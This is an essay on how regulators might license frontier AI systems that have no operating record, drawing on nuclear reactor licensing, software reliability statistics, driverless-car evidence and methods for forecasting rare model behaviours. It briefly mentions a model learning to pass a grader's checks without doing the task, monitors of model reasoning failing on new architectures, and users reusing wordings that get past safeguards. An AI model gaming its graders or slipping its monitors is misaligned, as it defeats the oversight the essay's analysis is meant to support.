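# Licensing novel AI systems that have no operating track record

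## What a licence decides and why a new design lacks the usual proof

Licensing requires a person or company to get permission from a public authority before starting an activity. The authority grants this permission, called a licence, only after finding that the activity is safe enough. Governments license nuclear power plants and new medicines this way. Researchers and legislators have proposed doing the same for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

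An authority that licenses a familiar technology can rely on the technology's operating record, meaning what people know of its failures and near misses from actual use. A new design has no such record and cannot get one until somebody runs it, which requires a licence. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem since the 1950s, especially with advanced reactors, which differ markedly from the water-cooled plants now in service. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this work since taking it over from the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s.

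### Permission before the fact

Most other ways of regulating a technology demand less of the company. Registration requires it to tell an authority that a system exists. Disclosure rules make it publish information such as test results or accident reports, and leave readers to judge it. Neither lets an official refuse permission. Certification requires an examiner to confirm that a product meets a standard, but permission to operate the product can be a separate matter. For example, the NRC can certify a reactor design, and a power company can then cite the certificate to settle the design questions, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) explains. The company still needs a licence to build and run the plant at a particular site.

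Liability, unlike licensing, lets a company start without permission and requires it to pay damages if a court finds that it caused harm. The prospect of paying can make a company careful, but no company can pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

A licence also determines who has to prove what. The NRC's *Burden of proof* rule puts the burden on the applicant unless the officer presiding over a hearing orders otherwise. Missing evidence therefore counts against the applicant, whereas it helps the company when a regulator must prove danger before it can stop something. This matters more for a new design than for an old one, because much of the evidence for a new design is missing. The National Academies put the cost of the tests, analyses and documents behind a reactor application at many hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of NRC fees of many tens of millions.

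The applicant must show, in the usual shorthand, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. *Issuance of operating license*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists the formal findings. The NRC must find that the builder has substantially completed the plant as approved, that the applicant has the technical competence and usually the money to run it, and that there is reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public.

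"Reasonable" describes how sure the regulator has to be, and "adequate" how safe the plant has to be, but neither means perfection. The D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court, quoted the regulator on the accident in which a reactor loses its cooling water. Engineers had studied that accident perhaps more than any other hypothetical one, yet the regulator still declined to claim assurance "as an absolute". An article from the American Nuclear Society (ANS) lists principles that NRC commissioner William Ostendorff drew from the statute and court cases: adequate protection does not mean zero risk, the NRC can judge it case by case, and the agency has wide discretion in deciding whether a plant provides it. That discretion allows a regulator to accept other evidence in place of an operating record, though it would also allow the regulator to accept poor evidence.

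### When the proof falls due

The first contested reactor licence in the United States was for a novel design, and the dispute was about when the regulator had to establish that the reactor would be safe. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissionable material than it consumes, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers were "at best noncommittal" about whether it would run safely, but the Commission issued a provisional construction permit. Three labour unions objected, and an appeals court agreed with them that the Commission needed the same definitive safety finding before construction as before operation.

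The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1961. Justice Brennan held for the majority that the Commission could allow construction on reasonable assurance about the "general type" of reactor, and leave the definitive finding until the company asked to operate it. Reactor technology was changing fast, and engineers might solve some of the open problems during construction. Even then, the reactor would reach full power only after a series of smaller steps.

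The unions feared that no regulator would refuse a licence to a finished plant after so much money had been spent on it. Brennan replied that the law barred the Commission from considering the investment, and that the company had knowingly gone ahead at its own risk. His reply answers the legal objection but leaves open whether officials facing a completed plant can really ignore the money. The Court declined to assume that they would fail.

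### How a reactor can hurt people

A nuclear reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, usually uranium-235, which releases energy and more neutrons that split other atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons and can stop this chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and roughly half a percent a day later. In a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, so the reactor still needs cooling.

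If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats, its metal casing breaks open and the fuel may melt. Radioactive material then escapes from the fuel. If it also gets past the reactor vessel and the building, wind and water can carry it to people, who are exposed to radiation from outside the body or from material they breathe in or eat. Very high doses kill within weeks, and lower doses raise the risk of cancer years later. Most of reactor safety is therefore about controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and keeping the radioactive material in.

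A light-water reactor uses ordinary purified water to remove heat. All 94 power reactors running in the United States in 2024 were light-water reactors, and they supplied nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, according to *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (White and Lutz, 2024). The water is under high pressure, so these plants need heavy pipes and vessels. A massive concrete containment surrounds the reactor as the final barrier.

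Designers of advanced reactors often cool them with helium gas, liquid sodium or molten salt instead of water. Many of these designs run near atmospheric pressure, which leaves less force to drive radioactive material out through a break. Some use fuel that survives much higher temperatures. Many move heat by gravity and natural convection, while older plants need pumps and electric power. The National Academies see possible safety advantages in these features, provided they work. But sodium reacts with air and water, and past sodium-cooled plants have often had leaks and fires. Molten salt can corrode metal and freeze in the pipes. Some vendors also want to omit the concrete containment or run plants remotely, arguing that their designs are safe enough to allow it.

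The word "advanced" is a little misleading here because it sounds like "safer". When the NRC was drafting new rules, commenters pointed out that the statutory definition covers improvements unrelated to safety. The agency chose the neutral term "commercial nuclear plant", according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

Some of these designs have predecessors. Several commercial reactors with other coolants ran in the United States between 1950 and 1990, among them the Detroit breeder, but White and Lutz found only small non-power reactors of such types still operating in 2024. In a 2012 report to Congress, the NRC described the research base for licensing advanced reactors as "much more limited" than the one for light-water plants, and as "almost nonexistent" for some of the most distant concepts.

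### What counts as new in an AI system

An AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it. A computer, rather than an engineer, sets the weights during training. It runs the model on many examples, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Later training reinforces answers that people or automatic graders prefer, or attempts that complete a task. Engineers can read every weight and still be unable to predict what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried, whereas a reactor designer can at least start from drawings and the known physics of the coolant.

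Deployment is when a developer puts a model to use or makes it available to others. The developer may offer it through a website or a programming interface, or may publish the weights, which nobody can take back afterwards. Many systems now work as agents that run programs, browse, send messages and work through many steps with little supervision. Harm can come from people who misuse a model, for example to break into computers, from errors in important work, or from an agent that takes actions its developers never intended.

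The Detroit case depended on the distinction between building a reactor and operating it, which applies only loosely to AI. A reactor cannot melt down before it is fuelled, but a trained model works as soon as training ends, and its developer can start using it inside the company the same day.

An AI system can be new in several ways, and each makes past experience less useful for a different reason. A new architecture changes how the model arranges its computations, so methods for inspecting or monitoring older models may no longer work. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have nothing to read if a new model reasoned in internal numbers instead of text. A new training method can change a model's behaviour even if the architecture stays the same. Training on task success, for instance, can teach a model to pass the grader's checks without doing the task.

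A system can lack a relevant track record even when its design has hardly changed. More computing power and data can produce a jump in capability, and the clean record of a model that could not write working attack code offers little reassurance about a successor that can. The developer may not know the size of the jump until after training, whereas a reactor applicant states the plant's power in the application. Autonomy can also jump without any change to the weights. If a company takes a model that answered questions and lets it work unsupervised for a week with access to a payment system, a licensing authority that looked only at the model would miss the change in use.

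### Three routes to a reactor licence

The NRC's rules developed around one technology. Part 50 of its regulations, which dates from 1956, licenses a reactor in two steps. A company first gets a construction permit based on a general description of the reactor, and later an operating licence, which it needs before it loads fuel. The company can finish the technical case while building, but the regulator may then demand expensive changes to a nearly complete plant.

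In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which offers a combined licence for construction and operation. The applicant settles the design questions first, and before fuel loading the NRC checks that the finished plant meets the inspections, tests and acceptance criteria in the licence. The drawback is that the design is fixed early, and a problem found during construction may need a new approval. The NRC substantially rewrote Part 52 in 2007, explaining that comments on an earlier draft had raised doubts about how the new route related to Part 50 and which requirements applied to which approval. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) counts only two reactors that won approval under the 1989 process and reached commercial operation.

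The National Academies suggest using both parts in turn for an untried design. A vendor could license a demonstration plant under Part 50, correct what goes wrong, and then seek certification of the improved design under Part 52. This seems sensible, and it implies that reviewing a design on paper will not catch every problem.

In its 1986 policy statement on advanced reactors, the NRC encouraged designers to talk to the agency early and described the characteristics it hoped to see. The 2008 version set a minimum expectation that advanced reactors would protect the public at least as well as current light-water plants. But these statements did not change the detailed regulations, so developers of other reactor types still had to seek exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their plants.

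In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, Congress ordered the NRC to write an optional "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027, with methods flexible enough for many kinds of reactor. In 2020 the NRC endorsed guidance from an industry-led project for use in the meantime. The guidance gives developers of reactors not cooled by water a systematic way to choose which accidents to analyse and to judge whether the layers of protection are sufficient.

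The NRC (2026) announced the framework, Part 53, in March 2026, almost two years ahead of the deadline, and it took effect on April 29. It leaves Parts 50 and 52 in place (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026), so an applicant now has three routes. Part 53 mostly states safety requirements as outcomes and gives risk analysis a large role. An operating licence under it still depends on a finding of "reasonable assurance", in nearly the same words as Part 50 (eCFR). A developer using an unusual coolant therefore has fewer irrelevant requirements to argue about but must still support the same finding.

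The NRC is still revising its reactor licensing rules. In July it proposed a broad overhaul covering design approval through decommissioning (NRC, 2026), and it has separately proposed Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors and other plants with similarly low risks.

### What can stand in for a record

Part 53 requires an applicant to show that each safety feature will do its job. The NRC's final rule of October 2026 lists the acceptable evidence as a combination of analyses, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience. Older rules for novel designs under Parts 50 and 52 require much the same.

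Operating experience is on the list, but a new design has none of its own. The applicant has to draw on earlier systems that share a coolant, a fuel or a component with the new one, and show that they are alike in the ways that matter. Analysis means working out, on paper and by computer, what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. Tests check parts of that analysis against real materials and equipment before the plant runs. A prototype is a plant much like the standard design in features and size. The operator runs it to test new safety features, with extra safeguards if necessary.

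The October rule also lets a commercial applicant cite the Department of Energy's or the military's authorisation of a demonstration reactor, if that reactor has run safely in tests. The applicant must still account for whatever has changed since, including the design, the site and the assumptions behind the earlier approval.

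## What a failure-free record can prove, and how long it takes

The best operating record a system can have contains no serious failures. Even that is weak evidence unless the record is very long. The required length can be calculated with a few lines of algebra.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n separate trials and has the same unknown chance p of failing in each. A trial might be a year of running a reactor, a mile of driving or an answer to a user's question. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a long clean run would have to be. To find the largest p that still fits the clean run reasonably well, set that chance at 5 percent and solve:

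(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, n trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. This is slightly different from a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what one believed before the trials. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. A single failure during the trials raises the 95 percent bound from 3/n to 4.7/n.

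Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a reactor design will have at most one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000, so the design would have to run for 30,000 reactor-years without a severe accident. That would take ten reactors 3,000 years, or about 320 years for a fleet as large as the 94 power reactors in the United States.

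Reactors worldwide have accumulated only about 20,000 reactor-years of operation since the 1950s, spread over many designs. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Counting only those, the rate is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, and three of the five failed because of the same tsunami. No reactor design's operating record has therefore ever been enough to show that it meets a target of one per 10,000 reactor-years. Regulators of light-water plants have always had to rely on analysis and tests as well. A novel design is worse off mainly because its unexpected problems have not yet had a chance to appear.

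### Why testing cannot certify very reliable software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to fly airliners. Aviation rules called for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This limit is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

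They then asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After a thousand failure-free hours, the program therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failing, and about one chance in a million of running for another billion. For an even chance of another billion, the observer would first have to see it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

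Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1991) considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is far too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

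Fixing bugs during testing improves reliability less and less, because the bugs that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

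Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, at one run per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one percent. Testers cannot check whether the versions fail independently, because joint failures are as rare as the failures they were trying to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. The same worry applies to using one AI model to monitor another, particularly if both learned from similar data.

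Western aviation authorities check that software developers followed good practice, rather than asking for statistical proof that the software lacks dangerous design faults, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing. Such testing can be realistic in a nuclear plant because a single protection system there usually has a modest reliability target and other layers behind it. For example, a shutdown system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands needs only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

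### Driverless cars before and after release

Driverless cars raised the problem again, this time for software that learns from data. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

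A perfect run is also the easiest case. If the cars kill people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If the cars are instead 20 percent safer than human drivers, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injury rates are much easier to measure because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that its rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months.

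On a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because the fleet could be larger than 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation at all, not whether cars already on the road have turned out to be safe. This reply seems right for licensing, because the extra miles can be driven only after permission is given.

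Once a company has permission, though, it accumulates miles quickly. The robotaxi company Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). RAND's hypothetical fleet would need more than two years to drive that far. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) describes an analysis made when Waymo's total had reached 271 million miles. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company said it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent.

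Those two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance. With that many crashes, chance moves the estimate by only about 15 percent either way. The choice of human benchmark probably matters more, and Loupia calls the results promising but in need of qualification because of the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles that found a smaller but still large gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Waymo's mileage has only just approached the 275 million miles at which a record without a single death would show that its cars are no worse than the average American driver.

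A record also covers only the conditions in which the operator gathered it. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that several cars had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. An average over 271 million miles can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, which make up a tiny part of the distance.

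A failure-free record can lose most of its value as evidence when the setting changes. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting count for about 120 in another, even though adverse situations are rarer in the new setting.

### Letting safe operation justify a little more

The rule of three ignores everything people knew before the first trial, so a developer who took great care gets no credit for it. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge. An assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the "prior") and then updates those probabilities with the result of each trial. But hardly anybody can defend a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the few features of the prior that he or she has good reason to believe. The calculation then uses the most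 pessimistic prior that has those features, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

In the version that Bishop and colleagues use, the assessor supplies one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If that is 90 percent, the other 10 percent is the probability that the failure rate is above zero, and the method assigns all of it to the single rate that makes the forecast worst. That rate is an intermediate one, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low rate would be unlikely to fail soon.

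Suppose the system has run for a while without a mishap, and its owner wants to run it for five times as long again. The worst fault then has about a 69 percent chance of having stayed hidden until now. The past and future together are six times as long as the past alone, so its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.69 to the sixth power, about 11 percent. The probability of no mishap in the future period is therefore

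(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.11) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.94

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for how much future operation still meets a required level of confidence. For 95 percent confidence, the horizon depends on the assessor's starting belief as follows.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further operation justified, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
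| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

With a prior of 92 percent, two months of failure-free operation justify ten more for a fleet of constant size. A growing fleet uses up that allowance sooner because more vehicles are operating at once. If vehicles are added at a steady rate, one failure-free year supports only about another year and a half. In one example, a factory quadruples production after five years, which cuts the further period the record supports from 7.2 years to 4.5. A regulator could use these calculations to set the pace of a staged release, in which a system reaches more users or gains wider powers step by step.

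The weak point is the prior. An assessor who is almost sure at the start can justify a hundredfold extension, while one who has little idea can justify almost nothing. If the prior is wrong, the first users bear the risk, and people have been sure and wrong before. Bishop and colleagues mention the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose expensively developed control system was certain to destroy it. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the assessment made before operation was badly mistaken.

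The 2022 paper describes other limits of its method. A simple safety monitor could plausibly have a real chance of containing no faults, but a complex driving system that depends on machine learning hardly could, so the method suits only the early months of such a system. A single mishap destroys the confidence entirely. Even strong prior belief saves less driving than one might expect. Someone who is 90 percent sure that driverless cars are a hundred times safer than a target of one death per 100 million miles would still need 69 million miles without a death to become 95 percent sure that the cars meet the target.

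### A billion clean queries

AI developers can collect trials far faster than reactor operators can. Deployed language models already handle billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Suppose a model has answered a billion queries without a serious failure. The rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about three in a billion. At a billion queries a day, that still allows up to about three failures a day, or 1,100 a year. That limit would be acceptable if the failures were rude answers, but disastrously high if they were usable instructions for making a chemical weapon.

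To show that the model fails at most once a year at this volume, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion queries without a failure, which is three years of full use. In general, showing that a failure happens at most once in a given period takes three times that period of failure-free operation at full scale. Serving more users does not shorten the wait, because the acceptable failure rate per query falls as the number of queries rises. There is much less evidence before release. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. After a thousand queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three per thousand, or three million failures a day at this volume.

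These figures assume that somebody notices every failure, that the trials are independent, and that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini concedes that the assumption of no change is normally false even for cars. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim is certainly too optimistic if the evidence doesn't support it even when all of that evidence counts in full. Real conditions for AI systems can be far from this best case.

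A reactor accident is hard to miss, but a developer may never learn that its system gave a subtly wrong medical answer or left a flaw in somebody's software. A developer that publishes the weights may not see the queries at all. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, a billion queries with no observed failures bound the failure rate at 30 in a billion instead of three. In practice, the developer does not know what fraction of failures it notices.

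Failures are not independent when users try to cause them. A person who finds a wording that gets past the safeguards will use it again and pass it on, so the chance of failure on the next query can jump from almost zero to almost one. A billion earlier queries from people who were not trying to cause a failure do little to predict this. Reactors do not face opponents who learn from each attempt, except in sabotage.

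All copies of a model share the same weights and so the same flaws. If a thousand copies do nearly the same task, the result is closer to one trial than to a thousand. A billion queries that came in batches like that would amount to about a million trials, and the bound would rise to three failures per million batches. The failures would also tend to arrive together, because copies that meet the same unusual input can all make the same mistake at once, which human drivers rarely do.

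Developers also replace their models every few months and change the tools and instructions around them in between. Three years is probably longer than most frontier models stay in wide use, so the record tends to end before it is long enough, unless the regulator has good grounds for counting a predecessor's record. A failure-free billion is still convincing evidence against frequent failures in ordinary use, and vendors of reactors with new coolants have no comparable evidence.

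### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats all failure-free answers alike, although some come much closer to failure than others. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the probabilities of such rare answers to forecast behaviour that has not yet appeared in testing.

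They first estimate the probability that each test query draws out the unwanted behaviour, either by asking the same question many times or by reading the model's probabilities for particular words. Then they take the ten riskiest queries and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the scores and extend it. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, they can use the rise from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent to forecast the score of the riskiest query in 100,000.

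In one set of experiments, they asked Claude models about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86 percent of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, their forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, against 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low would falsely reassure a developer. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was very risky, because many small chances add up.

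A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts concern failures that no tester has yet seen. The bigger difficulty is that the experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion in use requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range but lacked the resources to test this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and they list adaptive adversaries and new uses as open problems. Their method therefore reduces the number of trials a developer needs but still assumes that use does not change.

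Newer work makes rare outputs easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a method for estimating harmful-output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results to recover the original rate. But the estimate is for a given query, so someone still has to work out which queries people will send. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a behaviour occurs under prompts that resemble real use, but it loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). A licensing authority would care most about some of the rarest behaviours.

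## When the record of an earlier system counts for a new one

An applicant whose design has no record will want to rely on the record of an earlier one. The regulator then has to decide how much the two designs can differ before the earlier evidence stops counting. Under nuclear reactor rules, a company applying for a licence must supply new evidence if its design is sufficiently novel, and once the plant is running it must get new permission for any sufficiently large change.

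### When a reactor is new enough to need fresh proof

Section 50.43(e) of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*) applies to any reactor design that differs "significantly" from the light-water reactors licensed before 1997 or uses "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to keep the plant safe. A water-cooled reactor that relies on gravity instead of pumps for emergency cooling is therefore new under this rule, even though there are decades of experience with its coolant, mostly from plants with pumps.

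The applicant must show how each safety feature performs, either through analysis, tests and experience or by testing a prototype. Without a prototype, the applicant must also have enough data to check the computer models used in the accident analysis, and must show that the features work acceptably together. A reactor built entirely from components with good records could still fail this last requirement if nobody knew how those components would affect one another.

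The regulation gives no measure of "significantly", so the NRC has to judge each case. The cut-off date is fixed, so a passive reactor will still count as new after many copies have run for years. This matters less than it seems to, because a later applicant can cite those years as experience. The list of applications that need this proof does not include construction permits, so a company using the two-step route can start building before it provides the proof, much as the Supreme Court allowed in the Detroit case.

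The NRC's April draft of its October 2026 rule on demonstration reactors would have added earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the military as a third route alongside the two existing ones. In the final rule, the NRC treats that authorisation as information that can help an applicant satisfy 50.43(e), and the applicant has to show how it does so. The final version seems better, because a demonstration at a remote government site can settle how a coolant behaves without settling whether the plant is safe near a town.

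Novelty may soon also determine who examines a design. Under existing rules, every application for a design approval goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the NRC. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports the rule, which takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. One drawback is that applicants will have more reason to describe their designs as familiar.

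### Changes an operator may make alone

Operators replace parts and rewrite procedures throughout a plant's life, and the NRC could not review every change in advance. Section 50.59, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets an operator make many changes without asking. The operator compares each one with the plant's final safety analysis report, the document that describes the plant and its possible accidents. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

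- make an accident or an important equipment malfunction more than minimally likelier
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse
- create a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis behind the original safety findings.

Changes to the technical specifications in the licence also need an amendment. For changes that don't need one, the operator writes down why, keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

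The entry about new types of accident is probably the most useful one for AI. An operator could make every known accident rarer and still need approval if the change makes possible a new type that nobody has analysed. A developer that gives a chat model a lasting memory might reduce its mistakes while also letting a malicious instruction persist from one conversation to the next, a risk that a comparison of average error rates would not show.

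The test could also, in principle, allow many minimal increases to add up to a large one, because the operator compares each change with the plant as already modified. In a reactor, fixed limits, such as those on the barriers, restrain this buildup. The weakness would matter for AI because developers change their systems far more often and have fewer such limits.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would loosen the test in two places. First, an operator could use a probabilistic risk assessment to judge whether a change causes a "more than minimal" increase in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. Such an assessment lists what can go wrong and estimates how often and with what consequences. For today's plants, the relevant numbers are the expected frequencies of damage to the reactor core and of a large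 early release of radioactive material. The NRC must have accepted the operator's risk model in an earlier application, and the change must preserve safety margins and defence in depth, meaning independent layers of protection. The NRC did not allow such calculations when it wrote the present test in 1999.

The second change concerns methods of analysis. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that an operator cannot fairly compare results from an old method with those from a new one, because a less conservative method could hide a reduction in the plant's safety. The present rule therefore usually requires approval for a new method unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the operator's programme for checking its models against data and estimating their errors. The operator could then change the models covered by that programme without a review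 each time.

The NRC expects this to help advanced reactors especially, because they often lack large experimental databases when first licensed and could improve their models as operating data arrive. The advantage is real, but it gives operators the most freedom to revise their methods where there is the least data to reveal a mistake. The NRC partly addresses this by requiring a separately approved process for each method instead of accepting a single generic one. These changes were still proposals in late October, since Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule on demonstration reactors as the first major reactor change finalised under the same executive order.

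The existing test's criteria "may not readily apply" to new plants whose safety findings rely heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, according to *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. Part 53 has its own version of the test, under which an operator must also ask whether a change weakens defence in depth by more than a minimal amount.

### Approving a design once

eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* defines a standard design as one complete enough to use at many sites "without reopening or repeating the review". Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a standard design for a whole reactor or for major portions of one. When a company cites that approval in a licence application, the staff and the advisory committee must rely on it unless significant new information or another good cause undermines it. The approval does not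 bind the Commission or the boards that hear objections. A design certification, which the Commission issues as a regulation, carries more weight.

These approvals cover the design under stated assumptions about the site. For example, a vendor might assume earthquakes up to a certain strength, and each buyer would then have to show that its site falls within that limit. The old evidence counts because someone has written down the conditions under which it holds.

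Approvals are also lasting longer. Design certifications run for 40 years instead of 15 under a rule that took effect in September 2025 (frtracker.app). Staff approvals still expire after 15 years, but the NRC has proposed removing their expiry date (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). A long approval saves work if operation reveals little that the reviewers missed. But Westinghouse already has lessons to add from building and running two units of its AP1000, a water-cooled reactor with passive safety systems, at the Vogtle plant. The NRC will let it apply early to renew the design's certification using those lessons (World Nuclear News, 2026, *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule*).

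The closest AI equivalent to a standard design is a base model that thousands of companies build into their products. An authority could review the model once and let each company cite the result, provided the company stayed within stated conditions, such as no access to payment systems. The authority could also borrow a safeguard from the NRC's rules for factory-built reactors, under which a design correction the agency orders normally applies to every reactor made under the licence, including those already delivered. An AI developer could apply a correction this widely to a model it runs on its own computers, but not to one whose weights it has published.

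### How AI law treats modified models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives AI developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter lets such a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full risk assessment. The company must compare the two models separately for each serious risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, find no more than negligible or minor increases in scores on relevant benchmarks, and know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that would raise the risk.

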